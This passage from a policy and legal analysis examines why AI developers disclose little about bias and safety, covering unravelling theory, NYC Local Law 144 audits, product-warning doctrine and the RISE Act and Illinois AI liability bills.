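These figures show how much disclosure raises the model's value to the firm, but the developer collects only the part it can turn into higher fees or extra sales. If it collects half, a developer with the $40,000 model earns only $5,000 from disclosure, even when the firm takes silence to mean $50,000. The developer can spread the cost of a published document over all its customers, but not the cost of a test designed for one customer's applicants. That may be one reason developers publish long system cards on general risks but little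 about résumé screening.

### Claims that a buyer can check

Unravelling requires claims that buyers can verify, but a developer can still mislead them with a true result. Suppose a biased tool has a 30% chance of looking fair on any one small sample of résumés. If the developer tests it on ten independent samples, the tool has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of looking fair on at least one, and the developer can publish only that result.

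*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of AI markets in which buyers know less than sellers, identifies selective disclosure as one reason why unravelling often remains incomplete. Suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks, say less about limitations and safety risks, and choose what to include in their model cards. The study compares this to nutrition labelling. When labels are voluntary, makers of healthier food tend to use them and makers of less healthy food often do not. Mandatory labels shift demand because they also show the bad features.

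The staffing firm can test some claims itself, such as a claim that the tool shortlists two groups at similar rates, but these are the claims for which it least needs the developer's disclosure. The firm cannot easily check whether a failure is rare or whether the developer found others, and any result it does confirm may no longer hold after the next unannounced update. An independent auditor could check more if the developer gave it access to internal records.

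### Tests that nobody knows about

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has something to disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it can fail without this knowledge, even when disclosure costs nothing, because buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or has no result at all.

Suppose there are 12 developers, and the expected loss from bias in hiring is $10,000 for four of their models, $40,000 for another four and $60,000 for the rest. Only one developer in each group of four has tested its model for this bias. The one that found a loss of $10,000 discloses it, and the other 11 stay silent. Nine of those never tested, and their average loss is $36,667. Including the two that found $40,000 and $60,000, the average for the silent group is (9 × $36,667 + $40,000 + $60,000) / 11, or about $39,091. The developer that found $40,000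 keeps quiet because disclosing it would make its model look slightly worse than that average. The developer that found $60,000 gains most from silence, since customers underestimate its model's expected loss by almost $21,000.

With these three models, a developer with the $40,000 result hides it if customers think fewer than a third of developers have run the test. Above a third, customers find silence suspicious enough that the developer discloses the result.

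Customers can safely assume that large developers have run many tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal evaluations, but that much of this remains undisclosed. However, a customer cannot infer that anyone tested the model on résumés from older women. Readers of the AI Agent Index also could not tell how many of the companies that disclosed no internal safety results had any.

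A customer can reduce this uncertainty by asking whether the developer ran a particular test and requiring a truthful answer in the contract. If the developer then refuses to share the result, the customer learns more than they would from general silence. The question also gives the developer a reason to avoid the test next time, so it works best when the customer requires the developer to run the test.

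### How people interpret silence

Even when everyone knows the seller has the information, buyers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or report nothing. Another, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

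The senders in the experiment reported favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. If receivers had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, they would have taken silence to mean 1, and every sender with a number above 1 would have reported it. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence and guessed too high. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and they withheld more often when they expected a higher guess.

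In the staffing example, a customer that infers nothing from a developer's silence assumes the average figure, $36,667. A developer with the $40,000 model would lose by telling such a customer the truth. If more than three-quarters of customers reasoned this way and the rest assumed $50,000, the developer would do better overall by saying nothing.

Jin and colleagues found that participants lacked scepticism about silent senders when they did not get repeated feedback on what those senders had been hiding. A staffing firm gets very little feedback, since its losses are rare and it may never learn whether the developer knew of the flaw. A bank's purchasing department has more chance to learn, because it reviews many suppliers and sees some of them fail. Businesses, unlike laboratory participants, also have lawyers and consultants to warn them, so the experiment probably overstates the problem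 more for large customers than for small ones.

### Whether the customer can go elsewhere

A customer's scepticism affects the developer only if the customer can pay less or leave. The integrator chose the model, so the staffing firm may have to replace the whole ranking tool to stop using a model whose developer stays silent.

If the firm replaces the tool, it has to test again. The full test for rare failures takes a recruiter about 250 hours, which would cost $10,000 at $40 an hour. If the firm switched from a silent developer, with an assumed loss of $50,000 a year, to one with a proven loss of $40,000, it would save $10,000 in the first year and spend all of it on testing. A developer that knows this can stay silent with little risk of losing the firm as a customer.

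Customers who care about openness can choose IBM, which scored far above the average in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. If many business customers chose models for their openness, rivals would probably copy IBM. Customers may instead care more about what a model can do, or may find that the published information does not answer their questions. The scores do not show which explanation is right.

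### Rivals and attackers

Information that helps a customer may also help a competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as legitimate reasons for disclosing little about training data. It also notes that the data strongly influence a model's behaviour, so withholding them makes the model harder for auditors to assess. The staffing firm would care whether the training data included a company's past hiring decisions, and a rival developer might want to know too.

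Security is a good reason to withhold some details. If OpenAI published the hidden instructions that still get past GPT-6 Astra, job applicants could paste them into their résumés. The overall success rate of such attacks would help them much less, and error rates by age or sex would not help an attacker. Security therefore justifies withholding working attacks and the details of defences, but very little of what the staffing firm needs to know.

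Trade secrecy is mainly a reason not to publish results. A developer can still give them to a customer under a confidentiality agreement, as Schnurr proposes, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Because secrecy is sometimes legitimate, developers can also use it to hide bad results. A customer told that the results are confidential cannot tell whether they are valuable or bad and so, as in Dye's argument, has to give the developer some benefit of the doubt. Fear of litigation also makes it harder for customers to infer that withheld results are bad.

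### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a real-world test. Since July 2023, it has required employers and employment agencies that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The vendor that sells the tool has no such duty, although it often trains the model and holds much of the data. If duties on deployers make suppliers more open, employers should have asked vendors for this data and received it.

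This test is rough. The law requires audits and publication, which is different from imposing liability for harm, and researchers have no similar city without the law to compare it with. Most of the vendors are also more like integrators than developers of general-purpose models.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. A tool that shortlists 50% of one group and 45% of another has an impact ratio of 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied.

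For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City. They found no audits from employment agencies, the category that includes the staffing firm.

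Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same tool can therefore reach opposite answers about whether the law applies. If the staffing firm gives the ranking the same weight as a recruiter's interview notes, it can decide that it needs no audit.

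An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, is exempt or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the researchers followed up by email, 26 employers replied, and 23 said the law did not apply. Another had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs but kept them elsewhere, so the law changed where that employer used the tools without producing any new information about them.

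### Missing vendor data

When employers did commission audits, vendors sometimes limited the auditors' access to data. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. One interviewee called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance and described having to press a vendor aggressively for data. Two others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and their clients had blocked access. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems and sensitive data, and auditors often had to make do with controlled access to part of the data.

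Clients also caused gaps. One auditor described clients that had never collected data on ethnicity or gender and concluded from this that their tools could not be biased. Another client with no gender data assumed an even split between men and women because each makes up about half of the national population.

An employer that decides it is exempt has no reason to ask the vendor for anything, so its missing audit does not show whether the vendor would have helped. The follow-up replies suggest that employers' discretion explains many of the missing audits, but replies from 26 self-selected employers are not enough to estimate how many. Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that some employers paid for an audit and then kept it private. Among employers that went ahead with an audit, vendor secrecy appears mainly to have caused delays and weakened the evidence, though sixteen interviews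 are not enough to establish how often it stopped an audit altogether.

The published audits show how weak that evidence can be. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An employer may use an audit based on data pooled from several of the vendor's customers, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer itself. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same underlying analyses, so an employer's audit can reveal very little about its own use of the tool. Some audits used invented test data, and one of these generated applicants' scores at random.

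In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, which could change the impact ratios. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group and 50% of the most-selected group, and the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. The reported impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If all 50 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, and the ratio would rise to 1.2.

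Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The results also seem to have looked better at first than they did later. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas 53% of the audits in the later collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of this difference arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits, each of which contains many ratios. The early figure still fits a pattern in which employers with good results publish them and others stay silent. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps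 most, fall below 0.8.

Some evidence also supports the demand hypothesis. Of the first 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found, five came from vendors, which had no duty to publish anything. A vendor with a favourable audit can use it to sell its tool to employers that need an audit, as the unravelling argument predicts. But disclosure did not spread through the market, perhaps because so many employers could decide that they did not need an audit.

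### Weak enforcement

Employers also had little reason to fear enforcement by the city. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line, 75% of their calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible. The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same group.

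Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers had already identified these companies as publishing audits. The Comptroller's figure therefore concerns the quality of published audits and doesn't show how many other employers should have published one. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits. They report that the agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

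An employer that expects no penalty has little reason to argue with its vendor, so the law's first two years were a weak test of what pressure on deployers can do. That pressure may now be rising. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper warns them not to assume that a vendor-supplied audit complies with the law, which gives them a reason to ask vendors for more information.

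### Which deployers can get more

A customer's bargaining power depends on how much it spends. The staffing firm pays about $160 a year for the model, so an answer that costs the developer $15,000 would use up about 94 years of the firm's fees. The same answer would use up 0.3% of one year's fees from a bank that spends $5,000,000 a year. Norhashim describes banks in this position.

Governments can set conditions for a whole market. In December 2025, memorandum M-26-04 from the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies buying large language models to obtain certain documents, including the developer's acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. The memorandum was meant to keep political bias out of the models' answers. Leading developers already publish most of these documents, so the memorandum's main effect on disclosure is to give developers without a card a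 reason to write one, which other customers may also get to read.

Professional bodies can ask vendors for information on hospitals' behalf. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance that encourages hospitals to ask vendors about testing, known limitations and bias. A common list of questions makes it easier to notice when a vendor skips one that others answer. However, the guidance is voluntary, and a small hospital may still have to accept whatever its vendor offers.

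Small customers do not necessarily get the information that large ones obtain. A bank that receives test results under a confidentiality agreement cannot pass them on to the staffing firm, and once the bank is satisfied, the developer has one less reason to publish. The integrator could ask on behalf of all 100 staffing firms, but together they bring the developer only $16,000 a year in fees. The integrator would probably do better if it offered to pay for the answer. A $15,000 payment split among the firms would be $150 each, and an answer that led them to choose the $40,000 model over the $60,000 one would save each firm $20,000 a year.

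## When disclosure protects the developer: warnings and safe harbours

The staffing firm can pay a developer little for safety information, but the law can protect the developer from liability in exchange for it. Product liability law already does this to some extent, because a supplier that gave an adequate warning has a defence if the buyer ignored it. Legislators have also proposed safe harbours, which would protect developers from certain claims if they published certain documents.

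### How a warning moves liability

In the United States, a product's maker has a duty to warn of dangers that it knows or should know about, unless they are obvious. The warning normally has to reach the people who use the product, but courts sometimes let a supplier rely on an intermediate buyer to handle the danger or pass the warning on. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, whether a supplier can do so depends on how serious the danger is, how far the supplier can trust the buyer, and how hard it would be to warn users directly.

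Suppose the developer tells the staffing firm that its model marks down applicants with career breaks, and the firm lets the tool reject them anyway. In a negligence case, the developer could argue that it had warned the party best placed to act, and the firm could no longer claim it did not know. The warning would help the developer much less against a claim of defective design, because courts generally do not accept a warning as a substitute for a practical, safer design. Most of this law comes from cases about physical injury, so it would apply to discrimination only by analogy.

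Letting a supplier rely on a buyer makes sense only if the buyer can understand the danger, has adequate information about it and can act on that information.

### Doctors and prescription drugs

The maker of a prescription drug usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. A federal appeals court called the doctor a "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), and most states have adopted the rule. Doctors have training in pharmacology, get a label that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed, and can choose another drug or a lower dose for a particular patient.

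The rule does not apply when no doctor makes that choice. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic gave a baby an oral polio vaccine, and no doctor had weighed the risk for that child. The court held that the manufacturer could not rely on a learned intermediary. A tool that rejects applicants automatically resembles the clinic because no recruiter weighs each case. Reviewing 10,000 applications a year at five minutes each would take 833 hours, and avoiding that work is a main reason to buy the tool.

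The rule works less well for doctors using AI than for doctors prescribing drugs. Medical training rarely covers how to judge a language model's test results, and the FDA does not review the system cards of general-purpose models. Unlike a drug, a model behind an API can also change after the doctor has read its documentation.

### Buyers who should already know

Under the sophisticated user defence, a supplier need not warn people about dangers generally known in their profession. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), an air-conditioning technician blamed his lung disease on a toxic gas that refrigerant gives off at high temperatures. California's Supreme Court ruled against him because trained technicians could reasonably be expected to know of the danger, whether or not he actually knew.

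Unlike the learned intermediary rule, which rewards a supplier for giving a good warning, this defence rewards silence. A developer could argue that every employer has heard that AI can discriminate, so it had nothing to add. The same court's decision in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) suggests a reply. A supplier of crocidolite, a type of asbestos, argued that its customer, the manufacturer Johns-Manville, already knew the dangers of asbestos. The court found no evidence that Johns-Manville knew how dangerous crocidolite in particular was. Similarly, an employer may know that models can discriminate without knowing that the developer's model ranks older women below men with the same experience.

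Bulk suppliers have a related defence. In *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical* (2001), the highest court in Massachusetts let these suppliers rely on a knowledgeable customer to warn its own workers. Bulk chemicals have no package to carry a label, and the supplier cannot supervise every customer's factory. A developer can't easily warn the staffing firm's applicants either. But it can warn its direct customers through their accounts, so this defence doesn't excuse it from warning the integrator.

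The component rule, which Google faced in *Garcia*, protects a supplier whose part was sound and who had no role in designing the finished product. It would not help a developer whose model was itself biased.

How well these defences fit depends on the deployer.

| Deployer | Competent to judge the tool? | Has adequate information? | Can act on a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing firm | Knows hiring but not model testing | Rarely | Can review rejections, but switching means testing again |
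| Doctor using AI summaries of patient records | Can spot medical errors but not patterns across patients | Depends on the vendor | Yes, with time to read the full record |
| Large bank | Usually employs people who test models | Often, through its contract | Yes, can restrict the use or change supplier |

The bank fits best, but it already has the bargaining power to get most of what it needs. For the other two, a court that applied the premises strictly would let the developer rely on the deployer only after the developer had given it specific information. That would reward useful disclosure, but a developer can't be sure what a court will consider adequate.

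### The RISE Act, clause by clause

A safe harbour would remove some of this uncertainty by listing what the developer has to publish. The main U.S. federal example is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (S. 2081), which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced that June. A developer that met the bill's conditions would be immune from civil liability for errors its product made while a "learned professional" was using it to serve a client.

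A learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, must hold a licence or similar authorisation, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. A recruiter usually has no such licence, and the rejected applicant is not the staffing firm's client, so the bill would not affect the running example. The bill would cover some integrators, because it counts a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand as a developer.

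Before release, the developer would have to publish a model card describing training data sources, evaluation methods, performance figures, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. The card would have to be consistent with "industry standards" and at least as rigorous as the cards of "industry peers", but the bill doesn't specify any tests.

What this would require is unclear, since developers' scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index ranged from 14 to 95. If a court compared a leading developer only with the other leading developers, which all ranked in the middle, a middling card would be enough. One company with a much better card could force the others to improve or lose their immunity. But each would know that improving its own card might raise the standard it had to meet next time.

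The model specification is more demanding. It includes the hidden instructions the model receives before a user's request, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. A doctor might learn that raters preferred confident answers to cautious ones. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill has no exception for security, even though some hidden instructions could help an attacker. It also has no provision for anyone to review the justifications, so a claimant's lawyer might be the first to question one, after an injury.

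The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's "known limitations, failure modes, and appropriate domains of use". This may be the most valuable clause for a deployer, because it covers rare failures that the deployer's own tests would miss. But a developer that had never tested its model on children's doses would have no known failure to document, so the pressure to test would have to come from the comparison with industry peers.

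The exclusion for recklessness and wilful misconduct would put little extra pressure on developers. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it, while negligence includes failing to notice a risk that a reasonable developer would have found. The bill would protect a negligent developer that met the publication conditions. Suppose such a developer overlooks a flaw, the flaw leads to an error that even a careful doctor could not have caught, and the patient loses $1,000,000. Neither the developer nor the doctor would be liable, so the patient would bear the whole loss.

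After releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode, the developer would have 30 days to update its documents. If it learned on 1 March that its model sometimes dropped decimal points from doses, it would have until 31 March. It would keep its immunity against a patient harmed on 20 March unless it had been reckless. If it had not updated the documents by 10 April and another patient was harmed that day, it would lose its immunity only if the missing update had caused the harm. That would be difficult to prove if the doctor had never read the documents. Thirty days is also a long time for models that can change within about two weeks.

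### The case for the RISE Act and its prospects

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) argues that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between state laws discourage investment in professional tools. Lummis says her bill would not give AI blanket immunity, because developers would have to publish their specifications and professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

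The bill also has some support among people worried about advanced AI. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it. Training documents and hidden instructions can show what goals a developer tried to give its model, which interests far more people than just the model's professional users.

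VentureBeat expected industry lobbyists to ask for broader redactions, and public-interest groups to ask for shorter deadlines or stricter limits on opting out. The ability to opt out is a serious weakness in the bill. Publication is voluntary, so a developer could keep its documents secret and accept ordinary liability. For example, a developer would opt out if it expected $200,000 a year in claims from professional use but thought publishing would cost it $500,000 a year in lost advantage.

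The bill has not advanced. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* page lists no co-sponsors and no action since its introduction, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* page shows it still in committee. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Its proposed effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed. Newer proposals in Congress, such as the CLAIM Act that Wu described, mostly take the opposite approach.

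### Illinois considers a shield for catastrophes

Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham filed a much broader safe harbour in Illinois on 4 February 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. It would have protected their developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human did it.

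A developer would have qualified for immunity only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report summarising its risk assessments. Because the threshold was 100 injured people, a developer whose model helped injure 99 would have faced ordinary liability but could have been immune if the model had helped injure 100.

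The bill would have protected developers in return for very little information. The protocol had to include only "a high-level summary" of testing procedures, risk thresholds and safeguards. Developers could redact trade secrets and proprietary information without giving reasons. They did not have to publish anything about a new model unless they reasonably foresaw that it would differ materially from one they had already evaluated. They could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements for advanced models or to testing by a federal agency.

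California required large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. Illinois's SB 3444 treated compliance with another state's similar rules as compliance with its own, so a developer could have gained immunity in Illinois with documents it already had to publish in California.

The shield would also have weakened the incentive to take precautions against catastrophes. A negligence rule gives developers reason to take any precaution that courts would consider reasonable, but under SB 3444 they would have needed to take a precaution only if omitting it was reckless or violated a protocol they could write themselves.

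### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444 in the spring. PPC Land (2026) saw this as a shift for the company, which had mostly fought restrictive bills rather than promoting permissive ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the company supported transparency and risk reduction and hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

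Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which required developers to publish safety plans and made them liable for certain harms to children. Law professor Anat Lior objected that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for highly dangerous activities, where liability typically does not depend on the company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

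By mid-May, OpenAI had changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published part of OpenAI's written testimony to the Illinois Senate, in which Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

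Part of this explanation is consistent with OpenAI's earlier lobbying. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to California's governor, Lehane (2025) had already asked the state to recognise federal and international safety frameworks. But the shield was the central provision of SB 3444, and Transformer reported that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill never left committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May after it missed a series of deadlines.

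### The law that Illinois passed

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which grew out of SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and have it audited begin a year later.

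Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires disclosure but offers no immunity for it. The act expressly preserves people's rights and remedies under other laws but gives them no new right to sue. The final version also left out liability for harm to children.

Any developer of a model above the computing threshold has to publish the model's intended uses and general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and hire an auditor who has no financial interest in the company and can see unredacted documents. They then have to publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. Developers have to explain their redactions as far as they can without revealing what the redactions protect. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first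 violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company above the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

An audit shows whether the developer did what it promised. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors check each company against that company's own standards, so a developer with a vague framework has less to fear. The law firm Akerman's *Intelligence Alert* calls the law "intentionally modest". Still, a developer that claims to run a test will have to show someone outside the company that it does.

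The staffing firm will gain little from the audits, which concern incidents such as mass deaths and models escaping their developers' control. It may gain more from the list of intended uses and restrictions, especially if a developer has never stated clearly whether customers may use its model to rank job applicants.

OpenAI now presents audits as part of a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praises Illinois for adding independent verification to the rules in California and New York. He also wants the federal government to use testing to prevent harm, rather than rely mainly on accountability afterwards. State lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so developers are unlikely to leave to avoid their rules.

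### Long warnings

Developers have reason to write too many warnings if warnings protect them from liability. Suppose adding a sentence to a document costs $1,000 and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of defeating a $50 million claim. The sentence saves the developer $5,000 in liability on average, so the developer will add it even if it gives deployers more to read and makes the other warnings harder to find.

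Drug labels show how long lists of warnings can become. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, counted the side effects listed on about 5,600 American labels. The average label listed 70, and one listed 525. A doctor who remembered ten of the 70 at random would have a one-in-seven chance of remembering the one that mattered to a particular patient. Some of the length reflects regulation and real differences between drugs, so fear of lawsuits does not explain all of it.

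Doctors can miss even a prominent warning. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the warnings on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in some patients, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug according to its label fell only from 26% to 24%, 30% to 28% and 60% to 58%. Most of the dangerous prescribing continued even though these doctors were learned intermediaries in the full legal sense.

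People also learn to ignore frequent warnings. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable, because the software often warned about trivial risks.

The legal duty to produce chemical safety sheets did not ensure that they were accurate. American employers have to keep these sheets for workers who handle dangerous substances. In *Assessment of the Accuracy of Material Safety Data Sheets*, Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995) checked a sample of them for accuracy on health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. Only 37% of the sheets were accurate on health effects, and only 11% were accurate on all four topics.

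Warnings can work very well when they are specific and easy to follow. In the early 1980s, US health officials warned parents not to give aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox, because it was linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Parents had only one thing to remember, and they could buy another painkiller at the same shop. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay et al., 1999) reports that cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than two a year from 1994, though better diagnosis of similar diseases may explain part of the fall.

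A general warning such as "This model may produce biased results" gives the staffing firm little to act on. The firm could do much more with a warning that the model scores applicants 12% lower if they have a career break of over a year, and that removing employment dates eliminates the difference. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a case about the label on a propane cylinder, a judge wrote that "each extra item dilutes the punch of every other item". If other courts take the same view, a developer gains less from a long list of warnings.

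### Narrow intended uses and forbidden uses

A developer can also protect itself by stating that it intends very few uses. The AI LEAD Act would reward this, and Colorado's 2026 law also limits developers' duties based on intended use. Another Illinois proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer caused the harm by intentionally misusing a product contrary to an express warranty. That rule would give developers reason to word their warranties narrowly.

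A narrow statement is useful if it is true. A developer that has tested its model only in English should say so, so that a customer in Madrid can run its own tests or buy another model. But customers may still use the model in ways the statement doesn't cover, without any information about how well it works for those uses.

Drug labels show this gap too. Doctors in the United States may prescribe a drug for conditions that its label does not cover. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs were for such conditions, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. The narrow labels had not prevented these uses, and the doctors had less evidence to guide them.

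Usage policies raise the same problem when a developer forbids something it knows many customers do. OpenAI's rule against automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review is good advice for the staffing firm. But suppose 60 of the 100 firms let the tool reject applicants automatically. The integrator could notice that rejections go out seconds after the ranking, and could block them or tell the developer. If the integrator and the developer both knew and did nothing, the rule would not protect applicants and would mainly give the developer an argument against the 60 firms.

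Developers have made this kind of argument against users. OpenAI was sued over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT. In its November 2025 response, it argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. US courts often require makers to guard against foreseeable misuse, so a ban doesn't necessarily succeed as a defence. The defence is more convincing if the developer enforced the ban.

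### When a safe harbour buys useful information

A safe harbour is worth little to a developer that already faces little liability. Under current law, this is true of the developer of the staffing firm's ranking tool, so offering it immunity from applicants' claims would not persuade it to disclose much. Safe harbours therefore work best when developers face a real threat of liability, and a law that reduces that threat for other reasons also makes a safe harbour less attractive.

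In the running example, the total cost is $3,000,000 a year when the developer bears the losses. A safe harbour would shift the losses to the firms. The total would then fall to $2,500,000 if the documents let the firms see the improvement and the firms paid enough for it, but rise to $3,500,000 if the documents gave them no useful information. If preparing the documents cost another $100,000, the safe harbour would lower expected costs only if the documents had more than a 60% chance of working.

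Legislators could improve those odds by specifying what the disclosure must contain. For a hiring tool, they could require error rates by group, the test method, and known failures with their measured frequency. A requirement to meet "industry standards" is too vague and can let developers qualify with documents they already publish. Requiring frequencies would also discourage long lists of unlikely dangers, because the developer would have to measure each one.

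Someone also has to check the documents before an injury occurs. Auditors in Illinois will do this for catastrophic risks, but the RISE Act has no equivalent for professional tools. Without an audit, a developer could get immunity by publishing a document as inaccurate as most of the chemical safety sheets.

A safe harbour could also be limited to dangers that the developer disclosed. A developer that warned doctors about missing decimal points would be immune from claims about that failure, but not from claims about a drug interaction it carelessly overlooked. This is close to the learned intermediary rule, and it would preserve developers' incentive to test, which the RISE Act would weaken. However, developers would have less certainty, because a court would have to decide whether each warning covered the harm.

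Securities law provides some evidence that a carefully worded safe harbour can work. Since 1995, US law has protected companies from some investor lawsuits over their forecasts if they include "meaningful cautionary statements". Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, studied companies' risk warnings before and after the securities regulator made them compulsory in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies with a higher risk of being sued disclosed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. The gap narrowed after 2005, as the other companies improved. The threat of lawsuits and the condition that warnings be "meaningful" seem to have produced better warnings, at least for investors who could sell their shares if they disliked what they read.

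## When disclosure exposes the developer: safety documents as evidence

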